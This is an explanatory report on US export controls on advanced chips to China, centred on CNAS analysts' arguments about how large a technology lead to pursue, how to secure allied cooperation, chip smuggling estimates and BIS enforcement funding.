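# CNAS analysts on how large a technology lead US export controls should pursue

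## What are US export controls on China, and why is the size of the lead disputed?

US export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. They cover weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips are dual-use, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to the machines that make those chips. Officials had earlier aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in such technology, but in September 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would seek the largest lead it could get. People in Washington have debated ever since whether that goal is worth its drawbacks. Emily Kilcrease, Geoffrey Gertz and several colleagues at the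 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have contributed regularly to that debate.

### How a licence works

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, including exports. Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch by statute, as Joe Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare. The main statute for dual-use goods is the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, decides on licences and enforces the controls.

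BIS first describes an item in technical terms and adds it to the Commerce Control List. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the list entry and the destination, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS can also require a licence because of how the buyer intends to use the item, such as to build a supercomputer, or because of who the buyer is. It uses the Entity List to name foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and it usually refuses those licences.

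The exporter then applies, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review, which BIS sets in advance. Under a "presumption of denial," officials start from the position that they should refuse the application, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh the particular sale on its merits. By changing this standard, BIS can loosen a control substantially without taking anything off the list, as it did in January 2026 for some AI chips sold by the US firms Nvidia and AMD.

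A control that covered only goods leaving the United States would be easy to avoid. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a study of 20 cases of US economic pressure, gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but US suppliers soon realised they could legally keep selling to it from their factories abroad. In 2020 the government closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which requires companies anywhere in the world to get US approval before selling Huawei anything made with US machines or software. The rule covers most of the chip industry because it is nearly impossible to run a modern chip factory without some American tool or program. This makes chip tools a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that a few firms or countries dominate and can deny to others. Washington has since extended the method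 well beyond Huawei. One later rule bars TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, from making advanced AI chips to Chinese firms' designs, a transaction that would otherwise involve only Taiwan and China.

### From a relative lead to the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, announced the change of goal on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach, which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that the strategic environment no longer allowed this. For foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, which process and store data respectively, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

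The older goal of US export controls is a relative lead, in which the United States stays a fixed distance ahead of China and relaxes its limits as China advances. The newer goal is the largest possible lead. The two goals call for different policies once China learns to make a chip that the United States has refused to sell.

Suppose that chips double in performance with each generation. The best American chip scores 400, the best Chinese chip scores 50, and BIS restricts sales to China of anything above 100. Some years later, the best American chip scores 800 and a Chinese firm has made one that scores 100. Under a relative lead, BIS now raises the limit to 200. American firms can sell more powerful chips to China than before, but the limit is still two generations behind the best American chip. Under the largest possible lead, the limit stays at 100. The best American chip goes from four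 to eight times as powerful as anything a Chinese customer can freely import, and the ratio doubles again with the next generation. Under this approach, the Chinese firm's progress is no reason to raise the limit and, if anything, is a reason for officials to find out which foreign machines the firm used and restrict those.

The usual argument for withholding a chip that China can already make is that imports would add to its total supply, even if each imported chip were no better than the local one. In Khawam's account, China's chip designs lag, but its factories also cannot make advanced chips in the numbers its AI companies want. The argument weakens as Chinese output grows, and Sullivan did not say when it would stop applying. His speech also did not give the new goal a number of generations, a date or a limit on what the US should give up for it, although how large a lead is "possible"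 depends on how much a government is willing to give up.

Sullivan also said that controls could be more than a preventive tool. Citing the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year, he said controls could penalize adversaries and, over time, degrade their forces. That aim is more hostile than maintaining a lead, and a foreign government could reasonably interpret the two together.

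US export controls had already begun to change before the speech. Kilcrease dates what she calls "ecosystem controls" to 2020. These controls deny a technology to every user in China in order to hold back a whole industry. That year, the first Trump administration put SMIC, China's most important chip manufacturer, on the Entity List. American officials also persuaded the Dutch government to block exports to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips and which only the Dutch company ASML can produce. Sullivan stated the general goal, and three weeks later the United States issued rules on a scale that matched it.

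### The October 2022 rules

BIS issued those rules on 7 October 2022. The law firm Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), tied them directly to Sullivan's speech. Senior officials hailed them as a paradigm shift in policy toward China, according to *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe.

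The central text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A companion notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) lists the main changes. The rules added certain computing chips, and computers that contain them, to the Commerce Control List. They required licences for items bound for supercomputers or for chip production in China, and they brought more foreign-made products under US jurisdiction. They also restricted what "US persons", meaning American citizens and companies, may do to help Chinese firms make advanced chips. This restriction affects the servicing and repair of machines already installed in Chinese factories.

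Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes BIS as saying that it wanted to limit China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military applications. Banning only purchases would give Chinese factories a captive market and leave them free to equip themselves to serve it. Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent that. In the example above, they delay the point at which the Chinese firm reaches 100.

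BIS cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses as its reasons for the rules, but they also apply to ordinary commercial buyers. That makes them broad controls, which deny a whole class of commercial technology to a whole country, rather than narrow controls, which cover particular items or buyers and uses with a military link. Officials had come to doubt that narrow controls could work in China. When the government listed SMIC, it cited Beijing's doctrine of "military-civil fusion" and the risk that technology sold to a civilian firm would leak to the armed forces. According to Kilcrease, policymakers thought that only broad denial had a chance of slowing China's military advances.

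The new rules were so broad that they nearly shut down Taiwanese and South Korean-owned chip factories in China before Washington granted those factories exemptions. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and has kept revising them. The second Trump administration has since permitted some sales that its predecessor refused, but the controls are still expanding in other areas. The law firm Wiley reports, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that on 16 November 2026 BIS added controls on advanced chips and on certain foreign data centres that provide computing power remotely.

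### What the two goals put at stake

The case for a larger lead is about security, and mostly about time. FPRI's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment*, a 2024 commentary from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, treats delay as the whole point of the policy: while China's military modernisation slows, the United States can rebuild its own chip industry and Taiwan can strengthen its defences. AI raises the value of delay, because chips limit both how large a system a developer can train and how many users it can serve. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told Congress that the shortage of advanced chips was the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese engineers agree with him. In January 2026 the top AI scientist at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, put the chance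 that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most, and named computing power as the main constraint. (A company that wants to buy more chips has some reason to stress how badly it needs them.)

Export controls also cost American firms sales. Kilcrease cites estimates that the Huawei listing alone put more than $10 billion of American sales at risk, and Khawam describes the Chinese market for future AI chips as worth tens of billions of dollars. Under a relative lead, American firms regain some of this business each time the limit rises. Under the largest possible lead, the limit stays fixed, so American firms continue to lose sales of chips that a Chinese competitor can now supply.

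The dispute centers on whether the controls strengthen China's own chipmakers. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued in 2025 that strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon gain market share, and that the United States would keep more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips. His argument assumes that China would accept dependence if Washington allowed it. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that China's determination to innovate independently would be unwavering even with Nvidia's chips on sale, and that the purpose of importing them was to catch up better. The FPRI commentary, which raises the same concern about self-reliance as Sacks, concedes that China may be pursuing its own separation from American technology whatever Washington does. If so, much of the self-reliance that critics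 blame on the controls would have come anyway. The controls still add to it, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier, which gains revenue and experience that no government plan could have guaranteed.

The United States needs its allies' cooperation because Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the essential chipmaking equipment. If only American firms stop selling, foreign firms can sell China what US firms no longer may, which is known as backfilling. Washington has therefore pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching controls, openly or implicitly threatening to use the foreign direct product rule. Both governments acted, but reluctantly, since most US allies depend on trade, and on China as a customer, more than the United States does. Biden officials promised them a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on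 only a few technologies. Kilcrease comments that the yard may have been small, but "it contained all the most important technology." When Washington acts before its allies agree, Chinese firms use the delay to buy equipment in bulk and stockpile it, according to the FPRI commentary.

People who disagree about the controls acknowledge the same drawbacks. The FPRI commentary describes them at length but concludes that the benefits outweigh them. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Charles Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends pairing targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home.

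### The CNAS analysts and their funding

Kilcrease is a senior fellow at CNAS and directs its Energy, Economics and Security Program. According to her CNAS biography, *Emily Kilcrease*, she was a deputy assistant US trade representative, and before that a director on the National Security Council staff and an official at the Commerce Department. At Commerce she oversaw the department's work on screening foreign investment, not export licensing. She later coordinated export control policy for the trade representative's office. Gertz is a senior fellow in the same programme. According to Just Security's *Geoffrey Gertz*, he came from the White House, where he was director for international economics and covered emerging technology, and he had also advised the State Department's cyber and digital policy bureau. CNAS (2024) announced his appointment that April. CNAS's website still listed both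 as resident experts in September 2026.

CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and its publications reflect only their authors' views, so two of its fellows can disagree about chip sales without either contradicting the organisation. CNAS says on its *Support CNAS* page that it accepts money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, keeps full control over the content they fund, and names its donors every year. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals.

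Any chip or AI company among the donors would have a direct interest in export controls, though their interests may differ. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, as Khawam points out, while AI developers compete with Chinese firms that would gain from American hardware. According to the CNAS price list, corporate partners pay $35,000 to $125,000 or more a year and may request two to six private briefings with CNAS experts. Partners at the top level may also nominate an executive for the board of advisors, who can join only if CNAS invites them.

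Defence companies also fund CNAS. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) ranks CNAS second in funding from Pentagon contractors among think tanks that disclose their donors, with $1.42 million in 2024. Quincy campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy and criticises such funding. Foundations pay for some of CNAS's work on technology and economic pressure. The Smith Richardson Foundation supported Kilcrease's 2026 study, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, supported a CNAS report on global AI computing.

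## How large a lead do the CNAS analysts want, and how broad should the controls be?

Kilcrease accepts the goal of the largest possible lead on conditions, chiefly that US allies impose similar controls. She writes mostly about what would make a lead last, and much less about how many generations it should be. Some of her colleagues doubt that controls can do more than slow China. CNAS writers also disagree about whether Washington should deny advanced chips to every Chinese buyer or only to some.

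### Kilcrease's conditions

Kilcrease and Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar at Indiana University, responded to the new goal in *The Illusion of Controls*, which Foreign Affairs published in December 2022. According to its subtitle, unilateral attempts to contain China's technology ambitions would fail. Many commentators had described the October 2022 rules as Washington "weaponizing" its place in the chip supply chain, much as it uses the dollar to shut governments out of the financial system. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease answered that countries cannot easily weaponize supply chains in this way. They also thought Sullivan's speech had in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips and supercomputers.

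A week later, in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Kilcrease called the rules a "risky gamble." In her view, Washington had decided that damaging China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. Once a government stops selling a product, it can no longer threaten to withhold it. The gamble succeeds only if China cannot rebuild what it lost. Kilcrease had no doubt that this held in the short term, because American firms dominated important chipmaking tools and the design of AI chips, but she was much less confident about the long term. She argued that if Washington wants China as far behind as possible, it has to persuade European and Asian governments to adopt similar controls, starting with the most significant chokepoints and the products that foreign firms could most easily replace.

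In April 2023 she testified, in a personal capacity, to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her testimony, in the hearing record *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), took the new goal as given. She said that the United States was now trying to halt whole technology ecosystems in China, and that officials might stop distinguishing between commercial and military uses of emerging technology. She proposed that investment rules match export controls, so that if American companies may not export a certain chip to China, American investors should not fund a Chinese company that makes one. But she opposed screening all American investment in China, because European and Asian investors would replace much of it and American firms would bear the loss.

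Kilcrease viewed the controls more favorably by 17 October 2023, when BIS tightened them. In CNAS's *Export Controls on China* (2023), which collects reactions from seven of its experts, she recalled that the policy had at first looked aggressive and risky, partly because the United States was acting alone. A year later, she saw stronger alignment with allies and a better understanding of how companies evade controls. She called the controls justified on national security grounds, but incomplete. They made it harder for American firms to compete worldwide, and they did not settle whether Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through the cloud. She also expected China to push harder into older "legacy" chips, a risk for which she thought Washington was badly prepared. Three months later she asked Congress to assess whether country-wide controls on commercial technology work at all,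 so she evidently considered the case for broad controls unsettled.

### How foreign firms undo a control

Kilcrease insists on involving allies because of backfilling, in which a foreign firm takes over a sale that an American firm is banned from making. The damage grows over time because the foreign firm can spend part of the revenue on improving its next model, while the American firm has less to spend on its own. After a few product cycles the foreign firm may have caught up. The American ban then covers a smaller share of what China can buy, so a control that worked well at first can work poorly a decade later.

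Her example is commercial satellites, which Congress moved in 1998 from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the State Department's much stricter rules for weapons, according to the website New Space Economy. European governments did not follow. Kilcrease told the Senate Banking Committee in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024) that European firms then helped China advance its satellite technology. She called the result "the worst of both worlds" because American firms lost revenue, with minimal effect on China's own development. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 83 percent to about 50 percent by 2008, according to New Space Economy, citing The Economist. European manufacturers might have gained some of that share anyway, so the figures do not show how much of the fall the controls caused. It is clearer that the controls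 failed to keep satellite technology from China.

Whether the same will happen with chips depends on who else makes the item. Cordell Hull, a former acting head of BIS, told the commission that officials studied the market for chipmaking equipment before using the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. They found that American firms held, as he remembered it, more than 90 percent of the relevant part and concluded that they could act alone. He assessed the October 2022 controls differently because Dutch and Japanese firms also had a large share of that market. An American ban on AI chips could therefore work for some time without allied help, but a ban on certain chipmaking machines does little if a Chinese factory can order equivalents from Japan.

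CNAS writers had raised the problem well before Sullivan's speech. *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020) noted that the United States accounted for only 28 percent of global research and development in 2017. A December 2020 CNAS publication warned that opportunities for effective controls were becoming rarer as technical knowledge spread. On that view, Washington adopted its most ambitious goal while its power to act alone was declining.

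### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to

By early 2023 the United States had reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands. According to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, it restricted tools for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means more advanced.)

In a July 2025 interview with War on the Rocks, *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease judged this deal a political success because the three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the established multilateral regimes, to deal with China in particular. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with allies on Russia. But she called the deal a single tactical victory. Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control. For example,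 the United States prohibited its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories, but the other two governments did not.

In the October 2023 collection, Thomas Krueger, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, described another gap between American and allied controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled a narrow list of machines. The United States also restricted unlisted American items bound for advanced Chinese factories, so an American supplier could need a licence for a part that a Japanese competitor could ship without one. The October 2023 rules extended American jurisdiction to some foreign tools that other governments had left off their lists. Krueger assumed that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to this, and suggested that the Dutch might have welcomed it because Beijing would then put less pressure on them.

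Kilcrease noted in her 2024 testimony that most allies have the legal power to impose only the controls that a multilateral regime has agreed to. A new regime would have to include enough producers to prevent backfilling but stay small enough to reach decisions. She told the commission that India was the test case because it has strong technological capabilities and officials abroad had said informally that a regime without it might lack legitimacy.

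### Gertz on trade deals

Gertz has written little about how large the lead should be. He has concentrated, often with Kilcrease, on how to get allies to align with American policy. In a Foreign Affairs article that CNAS (2025) summarised in February, the two proposed "economic security agreements," in which the United States would lower trade barriers for partners that aligned their export controls and similar policies with its own. Better access to the American market would compensate allies for the sales they lose in China by matching American controls.

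The idea was partly tried in autumn 2025, when the Trump administration signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that contained economic and national security provisions. Gertz called this "big news" in a post that the trade lawyer Simon Lester quoted in *Economic and National Security Provisions in U.S. Trade Agreements* (2025). Lester, who had been warning against the "securitization" of trade policy, was less enthusiastic. Gertz (2025) replied on Lester's blog with *The Case for Bringing Economic Security Priorities into U.S. Trade Agreements*. A second part, on how to draft such commitments, drew on *Economic Security in North America* (2025), in which Kilcrease and Gertz had given the US Trade Representative model text for the agreement with Mexico and Canada.

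In *Economic Security in Trade Agreements* (2025), Lester asked what or whom the security was against. The objection matters because a partner that promises to align with American controls needs to know whether it is helping to keep China two generations behind or as far behind as possible, and the second commitment has no obvious limit. Gertz has since become more cautious about what such promises achieve, writing in *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation* that a binding promise in a trade deal does not guarantee that policies will align in practice. Using trade deals is also awkward for the Netherlands, the most important ally for lithography, because the European Union negotiates trade agreements for its members.

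### How long a lead could last

Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology and national security programme at CNAS, wrote in the October 2023 collection that the United States cannot stop China from developing or obtaining advanced chips, any more than it could stop North Korea from building a nuclear weapon. For him, the question was how long it could slow China down and whether it could, "ideally, maintain a permanent lead." The comparison arguably understates the value of delay. Once North Korea had built a weapon, it remained a nuclear power, whereas a country that has learned to make an old chip is still behind if its rival has moved on to newer ones. Chilukuri also set a limit that Sullivan had not, writing that the competition should not escalate so far that the costs to American consumers, businesses and allies outweigh the benefits.

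CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) is more optimistic about the size of the lead. It predicts that the gap in AI capability should widen if technical trends hold and controls increasingly hinder China. The country with the most computing power, or "compute," can run the most experiments, which helps it build the next generation of systems. But the report warns that the lead may be short-lived, because smugglers bring chips into China, American data centres struggle to get enough electricity, and China has put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry. It therefore recommends stricter enforcement against China and more sales of American AI to partners such as India and the United Arab Emirates.

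The report also cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. We can use this to roughly convert a lead in chips into a lead in time. If a Chinese developer is as skilled as an American rival but has 1/*k* of its compute, and that amount stays fixed, it can match the rival's current model once the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of *k*, which takes about 8 × log₂(*k*) months. A fourfold disadvantage delays the Chinese developer by 16 months, and an eightfold disadvantage by 24. Doubling the American advantage in hardware therefore adds only eight months to the lead, and would add less if algorithms improved faster.

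Copying can shorten the delay further. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1 came out. *Global Compute and National Security* reports that DeepSeek is widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how. The calculation covers only training, though, and a country with eight times the chips can still serve many more users, however quickly its rival copies the model.

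The case for a very large lead is stronger if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because the leader would have better research tools and a lead of a few months could grow. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds place this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, at the center of the current debate over controls.

### Every Chinese buyer, or only some?

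The best argument for broad controls is that AI chips have a very wide range of uses. Kilcrease told the commission that advances in general AI can support military AI, because both draw on the same expertise and computing infrastructure. So selling chips to a Chinese AI company could help the Chinese army even if the army itself is refused them. Narrow controls also require officials to know who the buyer is. Hull described a "shell game" in which listed organisations and their subsidiaries change their names or addresses after the listing. A rule that covers the whole country makes this tactic less effective, although smugglers can still use buyers in other countries.

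The argument for narrow controls is that broad ones weaken the companies the controls depend on. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), a commentary from the first anniversary of the rules, calls them too blunt to work over the long term. They block harmless commercial buyers as well as dangerous ones, and the lost business could erode the market dominance that makes American controls effective. The title points to renting out chips through the cloud instead. A cloud company keeps the chip and can cut a customer off, while an exporter loses control of it on delivery. But that same month, Kilcrease listed cloud access among the problems the controls had not yet resolved. Whether renting is a safeguard or a loophole depends on how well cloud companies can tell who their customers are and what they are doing.

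Martijn Rasser, a former CNAS analyst, suggested a middle course to the commission. The United States could keep selling China commodity products that matter to its economy, which would give Chinese firms less reason to develop their own and so prolong their dependence. But when a commissioner asked what sensitive technology the two countries could usefully trade, neither Rasser nor Hull could think of an example, and Kilcrease said she would happily import a Chinese cure for cancer.

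Even broad controls need a threshold, and the October 2023 rules show how hard it is to set one. The 2022 rules had used a threshold based on how well a chip communicates with other chips, which companies could get around by combining a larger number of weaker chips. Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, explained in the October 2023 collection that the new rules used "performance density," meaning a chip's performance on calculations relevant to AI divided by its silicon area. He thought the method was reasonable but saw that designers could get around it by adding logic that does nothing for AI. For example, a hypothetical chip that scores 600 on an area of 100 has a density of 6. Adding 20 units of such logic lowers the density to 5 but leaves the chip just as powerful.

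Controls on chips can be broad without broad controls on the rest of AI. In her 2023 testimony, Kilcrease treated chips as the easiest part to control, because officials can specify their performance and customs officers can, at least in principle, stop them. She thought open-source models were inherently impractical to control, because anyone with an internet connection can download them. An article in Just Security similarly argues that controls on AI software bring little long-term strategic benefit.

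Both designs can be tested against the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for China policy, acknowledges that recent controls have caused equipment shortages and severe bottlenecks for Chinese chipmakers. It still considers China the harder target, because Chinese firms can absorb restricted technology and build on it. It also recalls the anger among allies over the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s, in which a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it build quieter submarines. CoCom already restricted that equipment, so the affair is a warning that even narrow controls fail if a single supplier ignores them.

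Washington's response did more damage, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. The government imposed very tight controls on American machine toolmakers, most of which went out of business, and the United States came to depend on foreign suppliers. Japanese competition was hurting those companies anyway, so the controls probably explain only part of their decline. Still, Kilcrease fears the same sequence for chips.

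### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that American controls have sped up China's efforts to close the gap. It adds that the American market is too small to fund the research leading chip companies need, so lost sales abroad slow the United States as well. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls deepen the shortage of resources that motivates Chinese AI developers.

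Supporters of controls reply that China had already chosen self-reliance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that Xi Jinping's orders to pursue it predate the US chip controls. But ITIF's claim is about the speed of that shift, so the earlier orders do not refute it.

The CNAS analysts concede much of this. Chilukuri expects China to find a way to get advanced chips for as long as it considers them essential, and *Global Compute and National Security* warns that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. Sam Howell, another CNAS researcher, wrote in the October 2023 collection that controls could be counterproductive if they impeded innovation or handicapped American companies. The analysts answer that Washington has to use the time it gains from controls. Chilukuri wanted more chip factories at home,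 immigration reform to attract technical talent, and support for chip research and design. Wessner recommended similar measures three years later, so on this point the critic and the analysts differ mainly in how much they expect from the controls themselves. It is hard to measure whether the controls hurt Chinese chipmakers more by denying them machines than they help them by giving them customers.

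Events in 2026 give the sceptics some support. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Trump and Xi did not discuss chip controls when they met that May, which MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes partly to Beijing being in less of a hurry to get relief as its own industry advances. Washington had also already loosened some controls, so Beijing had less to ask for. But this is also what one would expect from Kilcrease's 2023 description of the bet, since the leverage Washington gave up was its ability to offer China something China still needed.

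## What enforcement and staffing do they say the controls need?

CNAS writers want BIS to have more money, more staff and better intelligence. Kilcrease also wants the government to measure whether its controls work. Congress has raised the agency's budget since 2022, though by less than successive administrations requested. Most of the latest increase went to enforcement.

### Kilcrease's proposals to the Senate

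In her January 2024 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Kilcrease complained that economic security strategy tends to be "a greatest hits list" of what the government already does. Individual departments wrote their own strategies, but none defined the economic relationship with China that Washington wanted. She cited China's push into legacy chips, which she had expected the controls to encourage. More export controls would probably not help, because China could already make those chips.

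She therefore asked Congress to pay for full-time planners in the economic agencies. The armed forces have long employed people to plan for possible conflicts, but the economic agencies had almost nobody doing this. The officials who ran the controls were too busy with immediate crises. The planners would work out how the United States might use its economic tools in a confrontation with China, and coordinate those plans with the Pentagon and allies.

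Kilcrease's proposal for evaluation offices bears most directly on the size of the lead. The Treasury had an office that assessed the economic effects of sanctions, but export controls had no equivalent. Without one, officials cannot easily tell whether a control has set China back three years or three months, or what American companies lost. Kilcrease did not think a high cost should rule out a control that security required, but the evaluation could show where other policies might limit the damage to American firms. She also wanted evaluations of newer tools, such as the foreign direct product rule, and of country-wide controls on China. The China assessment would cover the controls' effect on American competitiveness and the chances of allied support.

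Regular reviews of the Commerce Control List would address entries that have become outdated, either because they cover products that foreign firms now sell freely or because they miss new products that matter.

Kilcrease also worried about where officials get their information. Companies know their own products best, but they have a stake in what officials decide. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assesses each foreign investment that the government screens, and the Treasury has its own intelligence arm for sanctions. Commerce had an analytic office that supported enforcement, but Kilcrease also wanted intelligence support for licensing and for designing new controls, including analysis of Chinese-language sources. She endorsed no particular scheme for providing it. She also recommended think tanks and federally funded research centres as unbiased sources, and disclosed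 that she worked for a think tank and her spouse for a federally funded research centre.

She asked for a larger BIS budget to pay for planning, evaluation and work with allies, as well as the agency's growing caseload.

### How many chips are smuggled?

Much of the case for more enforcement is about smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for training AI that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. CNAS published the paper, but Erich Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Fist was by then an adjunct fellow at CNAS.

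Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so the authors estimated the number with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a plausible value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of totals. The model includes two smuggling routes, according to CNAS's online summary of the paper. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad as a front, order large volumes directly from chip or server makers, and send part of the order to China. The authors based inputs such as the number of these fronts and the size of their orders on real cases where they could.

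The result is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from press reports. The authors offer two rough checks. A Chinese start-up founder estimated that China had more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the authors' search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings that implied a similar stock. But several sellers may advertise the same chips, and both checks estimate the total stock rather than one year's imports. The authors also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000.

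A later case makes the low end of the estimate look less likely. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. Grunewald and Fist describe one smuggling order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. The charges are allegations, and the servers may have held other chips or shipped in other years, but a scheme of that size would be more than a third of the median estimate.

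The same authors had been more cautious in 2023, when they gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks smuggling has grown as they expected.

Prices also suggest that enforcement was weak. According to the reports Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. Smugglers who expected to be caught would presumably have charged more.

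### Proposals for catching smugglers

Grunewald and Fist blame the scale of smuggling partly on a staff shortage at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Grunewald and Fist add that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than double the $55 million they give as the agency's annual enforcement budget. That budget figure appears to be too low, because the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives $54.7 million as only the defence-related part of enforcement spending in 2024. The profits would still exceed the $87 million that BIS says it had for enforcement in fiscal 2025, but would not be double that amount.

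Several of their recommendations would give BIS more information without a large increase in staff:

- Companies would notify BIS whenever a controlled AI chip was exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. BIS could require this under its existing powers.
- Chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and BIS could make periodic proof a condition of a licence.
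- Congress would reward whistleblowers, as it does for violations of securities law, where informants receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. It would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep a share.

They also wanted chip companies to check their customers more carefully, and Congress to grant the White House's full budget request.

*To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence*, a September 2025 Lawfare commentary that CNAS republished, took up the problem Kilcrease had raised about intelligence. It proposed placing intelligence staff alongside BIS's lawyers and technical experts so that the agency could identify shell companies and smuggling routes before the chips left. It also argued that enforcement mattered more now that Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume some sales to China. Under a total ban on advanced chip sales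 to China, any such chip found there is suspect, but once some buyers may have them, officials have to know who holds each one and what they are doing with it.

BIS's own figures support the complaint that it mostly reacts. Of the 1,840 checks it made in fiscal 2025 on foreign buyers' use of American goods, only 54 took place before shipment.

### What Congress has paid for

BIS received $163.1 million for fiscal 2022 and $191 million for 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Its budget stayed at $191 million for the next two years, a cut after inflation, while the agency took on the October 2023 rules and the restrictions on Russia. The administration had asked for more both times. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, urged senators to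 fund the 2024 request in full and made the same appeal to the House a year later in *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $222.4 million | $191 million |
| 2025 | $223.4 million | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | Still pending in mid-November 2026 |

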